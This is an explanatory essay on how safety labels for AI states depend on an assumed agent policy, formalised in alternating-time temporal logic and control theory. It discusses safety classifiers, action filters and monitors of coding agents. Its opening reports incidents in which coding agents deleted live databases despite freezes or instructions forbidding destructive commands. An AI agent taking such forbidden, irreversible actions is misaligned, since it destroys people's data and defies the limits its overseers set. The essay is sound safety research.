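# Whether human safety judgments about AI states assume a particular policy

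## States, policies and safety labels

A safety label is a judgment that a particular situation of an AI system is safe or unsafe. Developers collect these labels from people, or from models used in their place, and train other models on them to make the same judgment automatically. Many situations are easy to label, such as one in which a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has just erased a customer's records. Situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet are harder to label.

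Suppose an agent can edit and delete a company's data, and has worked there for months without misusing that access. One person might call the situation safe because the agent edits with care and shows no sign of stopping, while another might call it unsafe because a single command would wipe the data. They may agree on every fact about the server, the permissions and the agent's record, but they assume different things about how the agent will behave from here on. The word "safe" on a labelling form doesn't specify which behaviour to assume.

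Similar cases have occurred in practice. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make and execute changes to a website from end to end. After a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent erased the live system instead of some duplicates, deleting years of course data that Grigorev later recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze meant to prevent any such change. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted another company's database despite instructions forbidding destructive commands. These incidents could be cited as evidence that write access is unsafe, but agents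 with the same access have also completed sessions without doing damage, so the incidents don't settle what the label should mean.

### States, policies and the people who label

A state is a complete description of the AI system and its surroundings at one moment: the files, the permissions, the running processes, and the instructions the agent has received. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each state. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the usual formalism for these, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of starting in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through.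 The policy and the environment together, rather than a state alone, determine how likely each trajectory is.

A policy covers states that the agent has never been in, so months of good conduct are evidence only about the part that applies to the states it has visited. Grigorev's new laptop may have put the agent in a state it had not visited before, without changing its policy. The current policy is the one the agent follows when the label is given, and a software update can replace it soon afterward.

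In labelling projects, "policy" also means the written guideline that tells annotators what counts as unsafe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues use it this way in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which sorts disagreements between annotators by cause: some annotators misunderstand the task or make mistakes, some hold different values, and sometimes the guideline's wording is ambiguous. The disagreement over write access would best fit the last category. From here on, "policy" means the agent's rule.

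A harm state is a state in which the harm has already happened. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A binary label requires choosing where on such a scale harm begins. A rater is the person who gives the label, or a model that takes that person's place.

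### From labels to a classifier

A safety classifier is a model trained on raters' labels to predict whether a new state is safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives an early and unusually explicit account of how to get from labels to a classifier. Its running example is a cleaning robot that should learn to vacuum without rolling off the stairs. The robot gathers states as it moves around, and between runs a person labels state-action pairs as safe or unsafe. The algorithm keeps every candidate safety function that agrees with the labels so far, and requests a new label only where these candidates disagree. The robot may take an action only if all of them classify it as safe. In a small simulated test, the method needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and the agent never took an unsafe action.

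More often, developers train a neural network directly on the labels. The classifier in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) turns each observation into a single number, and is trained to make that number positive for observations labelled safe and negative for those labelled unsafe. The sign then serves as the label for observations that no rater has seen.

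A single label can also cover a whole trajectory. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer and uses a detector to check for forbidden events after every action. One forbidden event makes the whole trajectory count as unsafe. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives every state the label of its trajectory, so 200 labelled trajectories of a thousand steps yield roughly 200,000 labelled states. Its filter worked nearly as well with only 2,000 labelled states, as the share of unsafe trajectories among those it selected rose from 0.29 to 0.35. Safety in those test environments depends on a few simple features of the state, which may not be true of a company's server.

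When each state inherits the label of its whole trajectory, the same state can be labeled both safe and unsafe. Suppose an agent gets write access on Monday and deletes a database on Friday. Its trajectory counts as unsafe, so Monday's state is labeled unsafe too. If a more careful agent is in exactly the same state on Monday and does no harm afterward, that state is labeled safe. The resulting data set partly records how particular agents went on to behave, even though it looks like a list of facts about states.

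### What the classifier is for

One use of the classifier is as an alarm that runs alongside the agent and alerts a person when something looks wrong. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI ran over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations, many of them planted by OpenAI's own testers, set off alerts of moderate severity, and staff then reviewed them. That monitor works after the fact. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents one that predicts safety, using the latest camera images of a small racing car to estimate the probability that the car will still be on the track some number of frames later.

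A classifier can also filter actions, checking each before it runs and blocking those it marks as dangerous. Claude Code does this in what Anthropic calls auto mode, which became the default on most paid individual and team plans in August 2026. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the filter blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter is a general language model with a long prompt of rules, not a classifier in the narrow sense above, and human judgments are used when the company tests it, for instance on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The filter still shows why an action should be judged together with the state in which it is taken. A command that resets a code repository is harmless unless there is unsaved work for it to destroy,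 so the filter now receives the repository's current status before it judges such a command.

The third use is as a training signal, where the classifier's output becomes part of the reward that shapes the agent. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had simulated users sort each step of a trajectory into good, unsafe or neutral, trained a classifier on the answers, and attached a fixed reward to each category. The agent's reward for a step is the average of these constants, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

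R(s, a, s′) = Σ p(c | s, a, s′) · R_c, summed over the categories c,

where s is the state before the step, a the action and s′ the state after it. The constants matter a good deal. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), which tested a reward model of this kind with a real user, set them at 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Put those into the formula, and a step that the classifier rates 90% likely to be unsafe and 10% likely to be good still earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, a small positive reward.

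### Why harm in the future forces an assumption

Some labels can be assigned without predicting the future. In the navigation task of Reddy and colleagues, the simulated user labels the agent's new position "unsafe" if it is inside a trap region, but not if it is one step short. The real user in the 2026 experiment likewise marked a car as unsafe once it was on the grass. Labels like these are clear and easy to assign, but with them the write-access case would be labelled safe until the data was gone, so an alarm trained on them would go off too late to prevent the loss.

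To serve as a warning, the label "unsafe" must also cover states from which harm will follow. For a pendulum that a controller must keep upright, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes the failure set from the states that lead into it, and treats labels as accurate only if they mark both as unsafe.

The state and the transition rule determine what each action would lead to, but not which action the agent will take. Unless every available action ends the same way, whether harm will follow depends on the agent's policy, so the rater assumes one, perhaps without noticing.

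In principle, a complete description of an AI system includes the agent's own program, and therefore its policy. In practice, no rater can determine a policy from a large model's weights. The formalism also keeps the policy separate from the state for good reason, since the same server can host a different agent next month. Even a rater who knew the current policy perfectly would have to decide whether the label should still hold after the agent is replaced.

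More camera views can't show raters what the agent will do later, so this problem differs from the familiar one of raters who can't see enough. Lang and Forré recall an early example of the familiar problem, in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and evaluators watching the video sometimes mistook this for a successful grasp, an error that a second camera would have prevented.

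*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that forecasts of this kind shape people's ratings. It argues that when evaluators rate an AI system's output right after an interaction, they rely on a prediction of how things will turn out, whose expected payoff it calls the foresight value. In simulations of a shopping assistant, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of customers' purchases. Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating largely fixed this. However, the evaluators in training were language models, the ratings concerned advice rather than safety, and the uncertain future was mostly the customer's next decision. The result supports the general point that people have to guess when they rate something by its later consequences, but it doesn't show what they guess about an agent with write access.

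A developer can wait to see what happens instead of asking raters to guess. Mao and colleagues label a sequence of images by whether the car is in a safe state a set number of steps later, after its controller has acted. The labels still depend on the controller's policy. Mao and colleagues assume a controller that nobody may modify, and with a different one the same images could be labeled unsafe instead of safe.

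Labelling actions instead of states only partly solves the problem. Deleting the database is plainly unsafe, but careful editing leaves the agent with write access, so one step later the rater must again judge whether that state is safe. Bennett and colleagues address this by assuming that at least one policy, known in advance, always takes safe actions. For the cleaning robot, this could be the policy of never moving, but for a server with a dying disk, doing nothing may not help.

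### A server agent with five states

A small example has all these features. An agent works on a company's server, which can be in one of five states, and each move leads to a single known next state.

| State | Situation | Where the moves lead | What the current policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read-only access | Every move stays in A | Makes no difference |
| B | Write access | Careful editing stays in B; deleting leads to D | Edits carefully |
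| C | Half-finished migration | Rolling back leads to A; continuing leads to D | Continues |
| D | Data loss | Harm state: the data are already gone | Makes no difference |
| E | Failing disk without backup | Every move leads to D | Makes no difference |

B is the case from the opening. In C, the agent is halfway through moving the data into a new database layout, and the script's remaining steps would destroy records that it hasn't yet copied. Anthropic lists attempted migrations against a production database among its own incidents. The rater has to choose a label for B, C or E regardless of how the agent got there.

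The rater might mean any of three things by "safe". On the current-policy reading, a state is safe if the agent never gets from there to harm by following its current policy. On the some-policy reading, which requires less knowledge of the agent, a state is safe if at least one available policy never leads from it to harm, whether or not the agent follows that policy. On the every-policy reading, a state is safe only if no available policy leads from it to harm. A and E each get the same label on all three readings, while B and C don't. C is the odder case because the agent has a harmless way out and isn't taking it.

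No published experiment seems to have directly compared which of these three readings raters apply when asked on a form whether a state is safe. The answer has to come from studies designed for other purposes.

The people who use a classifier may also interpret "safe" differently from the people who labelled its training data. Suppose raters call B safe because the agent they have watched edits carefully. An engineer sees that the classifier labels B safe, concludes that no agent could do damage there, and gives the same access to a new agent that nobody has watched. The new agent could then destroy the company's data, even if the classifier reproduced every label correctly.

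## Three readings of "safe", written in game logic

The rater who called B safe and the engineer who relied on that label made different claims with the same word. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a notation logicians use to verify computer systems, can express the two claims differently. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented it in 1997 and gave the full account in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Older temporal logics describe how a system's state changes over time. When a system has several agents, it often matters more which agents can control the change. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) gives this reason for using a probabilistic relative of ATL.

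### Players, moves and transitions

An ATL formula is true or false at a state of a concurrent game structure. The structure has a finite set of states, a list of the basic facts that hold in each state, one or more players, and at least one move for every player in every state. At each step, all the players move at once, and a transition function maps the current state and their moves to exactly one next state. A computation is an infinite sequence of states that can arise in this way.

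The server example becomes a game structure with a single player, ai. One basic fact, harm, holds only in D. A, D and E need only one move each, because all moves from any one of these states have the same result, while B and C have two each, for a total of seven transitions. D leads back to itself because computations never end and the lost data stay lost.

Chance events require another player, called nature. If the disk in B could fail at any time, nature would choose between "fail" and "keep working". ATL attaches no probabilities to nature's moves, so a one-in-a-billion failure counts as much as a likely one.

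### What a group can guarantee

The central operator of ATL is ⟨⟨G⟩⟩, where G is a group of players. Logicians call a policy a "strategy". The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of G have strategies, one each, that make ψ true whatever the other players do. More exactly, ψ must hold for every computation that starts in that state and in which the members of G follow those strategies.

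The part after ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ begins with a temporal operator. ○φ means that φ holds in the next state, and □φ, read "always φ", means that φ holds in every state of the computation, including the first. The formula □¬harm, where ¬ means "not", is therefore false for any computation that starts in D.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the operator with a train and a gate controller at a railroad crossing. While the train is outside, it can ask to enter, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. A train with a grant can either enter or give the grant up. As long as the train is outside without a grant, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩□outside is true, because the controller can deny every request. Once the controller grants a request, the formula is false, because the controller can no longer stop the train from entering. ⟨⟨train⟩⟩□outside is still true, because the train can give up its grant and never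 ask again. The train is outside the gate in both situations, but the controller can guarantee that it stays there only in the first. Giving an agent write access to a database changes the situation in much the same way, even before the agent touches any data.

When ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ψ is false, the other players may still be unable to force the opposite. For example, if two people each choose heads or tails at the same moment, neither can guarantee a match or a mismatch. So if ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm is false, no policy of the AI rules out harm, but an adversary may not have a plan that guarantees harm either.

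The group may also be empty. Then nobody picks a strategy that could rule out a computation, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true only if ψ holds for every possible computation.

### The three formulas

ATL has a formula for two of the three readings. A state is safe on the every-policy reading if

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm

is true there, and safe on the some-policy reading if

⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm

is true there.

The every-policy reading and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ give the same verdict, although the formula seems to cover more computations than all the policies together. For example, in one computation from B, the agent edits twice and then deletes, which no policy that always picks the same move in the same state can produce. The verdicts still match because, if any computation from a state reaches harm, the shortest one does so without visiting a state twice, and some policy allows that route.

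The current-policy reading requires a way to refer to the current policy, π. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, added one to ATL and called the result CATL, for counterfactual ATL or ATL with commitment. Its new operator C_i(σ, φ) means "if agent i committed to strategy σ, φ would hold". The current-policy reading is then

C_ai(π, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm).

To evaluate C_ai(π, φ) in CATL, one deletes every transition in which the AI makes a move other than the one π prescribes, then checks whether φ is true in the remaining model. This avoids a problem with the ordinary "if ... then" of classical logic, where a conditional with a false antecedent is always true. Under that reading, "if the AI follows π, then φ" would be true for every φ whenever the AI doesn't in fact follow π.

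Van der Hoek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rocket that is in London with an empty tank. Three agents can act on it, but only agent 3 can refuel it. In some computations, the rocket leaves London. But if agent 3 commits to doing nothing, every transition with refuelling is removed, and the rocket stays in London in all the remaining computations.

On the server, π edits in B and continues the migration in C, so trimming removes the delete move from B and the rollback from C. The five remaining transitions go from A to A, from B to B, and from C, D and E to D. Harm never follows from A or B, so the formula is true in those two states and false in the other three.

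Trimming deletes moves but never states. C therefore stays in the model, and the formula still has a truth value there, even though an agent that starts in A or B and follows π never reaches C. A rater who must label C without knowing how the agent got there needs that truth value.

The commitment operator fixes an agent's strategy without requiring the agent to promise anything. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga note in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* that a fixed strategy can simply be a description of an agent's behaviour from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer. A rater's label depends on π in this sense.

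### Policies that involve chance

A strategy in CATL picks one move per state, but a language model's policy usually spreads probability over several. The obvious extension is to keep every move that π gives positive probability and delete the rest. Under that rule, B is unsafe if the agent has even a 1-in-1,000 chance of deleting the data at each step. This is strict but defensible, since the agent's chance of deleting the data within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

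Someone who can accept a little risk may prefer a threshold. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety during reinforcement learning, defines S(π, ε) as the set of states whose risk under policy π is at most ε. If risk means the probability of ever reaching harm, S(π, 0) is the current-policy safe set.

In probabilistic models, too, fixing a policy removes every choice and leaves only the environment's probabilities, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which calls the result of applying a policy to a Markov decision process an "induced" chain. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built such chains for language models. Their tool describes a state to the model in a prompt, turns the answer into an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to.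 When there are no new states to add, the program Storm computes the exact probability of an event such as a taxi running out of fuel. They also tested the tool on crossing a frozen lake with holes in it and trading stocks without going bankrupt.

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer, and their method only works for tasks that someone has modelled in full. Unlike CATL's trimming, the tool starts from a single state and leaves out everything the language model would never reach. This matters for labels because a run that starts in B produces no verdict on C.

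### Why the implications run only one way

Every-policy safety implies current-policy safety. Trimming only removes transitions, so every computation in the trimmed model is also in the full one. If all computations in the full model avoid harm, so do all those in the trimmed model. Van der Hoek and colleagues state a more general version in the first half of their Proposition 2: a formula about all computations, built up from basic facts and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, stays true under any commitment.

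Current-policy safety in turn implies some-policy safety. The second half of the proposition doesn't quite cover this step, because it deals with what all the players can achieve together and the AI may not be the only player, so the step needs its own argument. The computations that start from a state in the trimmed model are exactly those in which the AI follows π and the others do as they like. If all these computations avoid harm, π is itself a strategy of the kind ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm requires.

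Neither implication holds in reverse. B is safe under the current policy but not under every policy, because a different policy could take the delete move. C is safe under some policy, namely one that rolls back, but not under the current policy, which destroys the data.

Listing the policies makes the difference between the readings clearer. The server agent has a real choice only in B and C, so four policies differ in effect, and each has its own safe set.

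| Move in B | Move in C | States from which this policy never leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Roll back | A, B, C |
| Edit | Continue (the current policy) | A, B |
| Delete | Roll back | A, C |
| Delete | Continue | A |

A state is safe on the every-policy reading if it appears in all four rows, which only A does. It is safe on the some-policy reading if it appears in at least one row, as A, B and C do. The first set is also the safe set of the policy in the bottom row, and the second is the safe set of the policy in the top row.

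In any finite game structure, a rater who applies the some-policy reading gives the same labels as one who applies the current-policy reading to the most careful agent possible. Wherever it can, that agent makes a move that keeps the system in the some-policy safe set whatever the other players do, so its policy never leads to harm from any state in that set. Similarly, a rater who applies the every-policy reading gives the same labels as one who applies the current-policy reading to the most destructive agent possible. That agent plays its part in a shortest route to harm wherever one exists, so only the states in the every-policy safe set are safe under its policy. All three raters can be described as predicting what an agent will do, but they have different agents in mind.

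### Computing the safe sets

Listing policies soon becomes impossible, because their number multiplies with every state that offers a choice. Alur and colleagues give a method that avoids listing them. To find the states where ⟨⟨G⟩⟩□¬harm is true, the method starts with all the states without harm. It then removes each state from which G can't force the next state to be one of those remaining, and repeats this step until a round removes nothing.

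For the server, the starting list is A, B, C and E. On the every-policy reading, G is empty, so a state stays only if all its moves lead to states on the list. B, C and E each have a move to D, so they drop out and only A is left. On the some-policy reading, one move to a listed state is enough. B has a move to itself and C has a move to A, so only E drops out. The current-policy reading applies the every-policy test to the trimmed model. There, the only remaining moves from C and E lead to D, so A and B are left. A second round removes nothing on any of the three readings.

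Larger models take more rounds. Suppose there were a sixth state, F, from which every move leads to E. The first round would keep F, because E is still on the list at that point, and the second would remove F. Each round removes states one move further from the harm.

| State | Every-policy reading | Current-policy reading | Some-policy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read-only access | Safe | Safe | Safe |
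| B: write access, agent edits carefully | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| C: half-finished migration, agent continues | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| D: data loss | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| E: failing disk without backup | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Each of the three readings gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", which makes eight possible combinations. The implications between the readings rule out four of these, and the other four all occur in the table. Some disagreements between raters therefore can't be explained by different readings alone. For example, if a rater using the every-policy reading calls a state safe and a rater using the some-policy reading calls it unsafe, at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

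Alur and colleagues prove that model checking, which means checking whether a formula is true in a model, takes time proportional to m · ℓ for ATL, where m is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. Van der Hoek and colleagues obtain the same bound for CATL, and trimming a model takes time proportional to m. All three readings are computationally feasible to check once somebody has written down the model, but the current-policy reading also requires knowing the AI's move in every state.

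Writing down the model is the hard part. A server fully described by 30 yes-or-no facts already has more than a billion possible states, and a real server needs far more than 30. Additional players also add transitions, since two players with ten moves each produce a hundred per state. ATL also assumes that the players see the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that if players see only part of it, no algorithm can settle every case. A developer who can't enumerate the states has good reason to train a classifier on labels instead, but the labels then have to supply what the formula would have made explicit.

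### Why ATL cannot name the current policy

In ATL, ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩ means that the AI has a suitable strategy, but it does not specify which one. Troquard and Walther point out in *ATL with contexts* that strategies belong to the semantics of ATL and never appear in its formulas.

No ATL formula can express the current-policy reading. Suppose two identical servers are both in state C, and the agent on the first continues the migration while the agent on the second rolls it back. The states, moves and transitions are the same on both servers, so every ATL formula has the same truth value on both. Yet on the current-policy reading, C is unsafe on the first server and safe on the second.

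One can still use ATL by trimming the model by hand and then checking ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm. Gross and colleagues do something close to this when they build only the part of the model that the language model's choices can reach. However, trimming removes information that the other two readings depend on. It removes the rollback that made C safe on the some-policy reading, so ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm is false in C. CATL keeps the full model and trims it only while evaluating the formula inside C_ai.

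### Commitments that an agent cannot revoke

Inside the commitment operator, the agent has no alternatives left. Van der Hoek and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that reaches a state with two moves, one that does nothing and one that kills it. They call the agent free in that state, because it can make "dead" true next and can also make it false:

free = ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○dead ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○¬dead,

where ∧ means "and". As soon as the agent commits to either strategy, the trimmed model contains only one of the two moves, and "free" is false.

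B has the same shape, with editing in place of doing nothing and deletion in place of death. People might well describe B by saying that the agent behaves well but could wipe the data at any moment. The obvious translation of the second half, C_ai(π, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□⟨⟨ai⟩⟩○harm), is false in B, because trimming has removed the delete move before anyone asks what the agent could do. For the present moment there is an easy repair, which is to put the ability outside the commitment:

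C_ai(π, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm) ∧ ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩○harm.

This is true in B, but it doesn't cover later moments. Covering them would require following π for a while and then asking what the agent could do if it stopped following π.

Plain ATL may err in the other direction. Ågotnes and colleagues consider an agent that can either wait or take control of a shared resource, which it can do only once. In ATL, it is true that the agent can ensure that it is always able to take control at the next step. It does this by waiting forever, because it can choose a new strategy when the inner claim about ability is evaluated. With irrevocable strategies the claim is false, because an agent committed to waiting can't take control. They prove that no ATL formula expresses ability under irrevocable strategies in general.

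None of this changes the verdict table, because the three formulas contain no claim about the AI's abilities inside another strategy. But under the current-policy reading, the verdict that B is safe assumes that the AI follows π forever, and a software update next month would make that assumption false. A rater who calls B safe "for now" has a revocable policy in mind, which CATL cannot express directly.

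Several later logics do. In ATLES, short for ATL with explicit strategies, each ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ can carry its own list of named commitments, as Troquard and Walther explain. The current-policy reading becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm with the commitment "ai follows π" attached to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. A nested operator can release the agent by omitting the commitment, and a later one can restore it. The claim that the agent could wipe the data at any moment is then true in B, as it should be, because only the outer operator commits the agent to π, and the inner ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩○harm leaves it free to deviate.

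Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, keep earlier strategies in force until the formula replaces or releases them, whereas each operator in ATL discards the strategies chosen before it. This logic has no name for the current policy either, so one supplies it as the initial context for evaluating the formula. The added expressive power makes model checking harder, and with k nested strategy operators, the worst-case time grows like a tower of k exponentials. If strategies may depend only on the current state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is far easier but probably still has no efficient algorithm.

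Strategy Logic goes furthest by treating strategies as objects with variables of their own. In the notation of Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Strategies*, x means "for all strategies x", ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", and (ai, x) assigns x to the AI. On the one-player server, all three readings then share the core (ai, x)□¬harm:

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every-policy | x (ai, x) □¬harm |
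| Current-policy | (ai, x) □¬harm, with π as the value of x |
| Some-policy | ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ (ai, x) □¬harm |

The core is neither true nor false unless someone quantifies over x or gives it a value, and a form that asks raters only whether a state is safe leaves x open in the same way. Strategy Logic can also assign one strategy to two agents, which would suit two copies of the same model on different servers. Model checking for Strategy Logic is as difficult as for ATL with strategy contexts; Mogavero and colleagues call the problem's complexity non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. CATL is enough for the three readings, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of transitions.

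## Safe under the current policy and safe under some policy

On the server, the current-policy and some-policy readings disagree only about C, the half-finished migration. With a car, the disagreement can be measured in metres. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. This car's brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², so it can stop in 25 m, but its current policy brakes at only 4 m/s², so it takes 50 m.

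If the obstacle is instead 40 m away, the state is unsafe on the current-policy reading, because the car will hit the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s. It is safe on the some-policy reading, because hard braking would stop the car with 15 m to spare. A rater who knows the speed, the distance and the brakes can work out that a safe stop is possible, but would have to know the driving software to say whether it will happen. The two readings differ for obstacles between 25 and 50 m away at 20 m/s, and between 100 and 200 m away at 40 m/s, since stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

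A rater also has to look far enough ahead. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulate a similar car that can brake at up to 10 m/s². One of their controllers plans only half a second ahead, in five steps of 0.1 seconds. It brakes too gently at first, and by the time it can foresee the collision, even full braking can't prevent it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues call a state "initially feasible" if some policy satisfies the constraint that the controller is checking now, and "endlessly feasible" if this stays true at every later step. A rater who calls the car safe because it won't hit anything in the next half second has checked only initial feasibility.

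### Two value functions and two regions

Control theorists express both verdicts as functions of the state. Let h(x) be positive if x is a harm state, and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h can be minus the distance to the obstacle. From a starting state x₀, a policy π leads through states x₁, x₂ and so on, and

V^π(x₀) = the largest value of h(x_t) over all t ≥ 0.

So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, use this function, which measures the worst harm that π will ever cause from x₀. The best that any policy can achieve is

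V*(x₀) = the smallest value of V^π(x₀) over all policies π.

For the car at 40 m, V^π is 50 − 40 = 10, since the car would overshoot by 10 m if the obstacle didn't stop it. V* is 25 − 40 = −15.

The region X^π contains the states where V^π ≤ 0, and X* contains those where V* ≤ 0. X^π is therefore the safe set on the current-policy reading and X* the safe set on the some-policy reading. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the two regions directly, without a value function. Because current-policy safety implies some-policy safety, X^π always lies inside X*, or in symbols X^π ⊆ X*. (In their notation V^π stands for expected reward, and a separate "feasibility function" F^π describes safety.)

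Both functions can be computed one step at a time. Writing x′ for the next state and u for an action,

V^π(x) = max{h(x), V^π(x′)}, where π chooses the action, and

V*(x) = max{h(x), min over u of V*(x′)}.

V* and V^π differ only in the minimum over u. V* is computed for a car that takes the best available action now and at every later step, while V^π is computed for a car that follows π.

Several other functions define the same region X^π. Yang and colleagues use one of them, γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the car at 40 m reaches the obstacle at step 28, so its score is about 0.75. A car that has already crashed scores 1, and one that will never crash scores 0. This function measures how soon the harm comes, while V^π measures how bad it gets. Raters who give a danger score instead of a yes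 or no could be rating either one, even if they agree about the policy.

The following table shows what happens to the car as it brakes under its current policy.

| Distance left | Speed | V^π | V* | Current-policy reading | Some-policy reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20.0 m/s | 10 | −15 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 20 m | 15.5 m/s | 10 | −5 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 10 m | 12.6 m/s | 10 | 0 | Unsafe | Safe, with nothing to spare |
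| 5 m | 11.0 m/s | 10 | 2.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

V^π stays at 10 because the outcome under π never changes. V* rises as the car uses up the room it would need for a hard stop.

Training changes X^π but not X*. The feasible policy iteration algorithm updates a policy to earn more reward inside its current X^π and to become safer outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that X^π then never shrinks and eventually equals X*, provided that there are finitely many states and every action has one known result. If labels describe safety under the current policy, this training can make "unsafe" labels outdated but not "safe" ones. Ordinary training doesn't have this guarantee, so it can make either kind of label outdated.

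### Safety as a game against a disturbance

The car's stopping distances assume a dry road. Engineers who want to allow for ice, wind or other drivers often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that treats everything outside the controller's power as an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain it in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart horizontally. The first pilot tries to keep that distance, while an opponent called the disturbance flies the second aircraft and tries to close in. The method computes the set of states from which the disturbance can force a loss of separation within a given time, however well the first pilot flies. All other states are safe, and the solution also gives the first pilot a way to stay in them.

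The result depends on what each player knows. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is that the disturbance may depend on the controls applied so far but not on later ones. This gives the disturbance an advantage, because it can respond to the controller's input as soon as it is applied. Bansal and colleagues point out that a real disturbance doesn't have to react to the controller in this way. One of the gusts of wind that might occur will be the worst for the chosen steering, and a guarantee has to cover that gust.

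*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as safe if, for every strategy of the disturbance, the controller has some sequence of inputs that avoids failure. This is a some-policy reading with an adversarial disturbance, much like the ATL formula. If ice can take up to 2 m/s² off the car's braking, a full stop from 20 m/s needs 400/12, or about 33 m. At 30 m, the car is then safe on a dry road but unsafe if ice is possible. The current-policy version fixes the controller's inputs to those of π and varies only the disturbance. The gentle policy would then brake at 2 m/s² on ice and need 100 m.

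To solve the game, the method replaces the yes-or-no question with a numerical one, such as how close the aircraft will come, and solves a differential equation for the answer. States on one side of zero are safe and those on the other are unsafe. Hirsch and colleagues found that published versions of this last step go wrong exactly at zero unless the problem meets two extra conditions. In one counterexample, some states count as unsafe under the standard theorem even though the controller can always dodge the obstacle from them. They don't expect this to cause problems in practice. The amount of computation is a bigger problem, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables, and So and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about five variables.

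### Faults

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives definitions for identifying which action caused a harm. A policy is safe in a state if following it from there never leads to failure. A state is safe if it has a safe policy. A fault is a state-action pair in which the state is safe but the policy's action there can lead to an unsafe state. The state labels therefore follow the some-policy reading, and only the policy labels depend on the policy under test.

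On the server, the fault is continuing the migration in C. E, the failing disk, contains no fault, because it is already unsafe.

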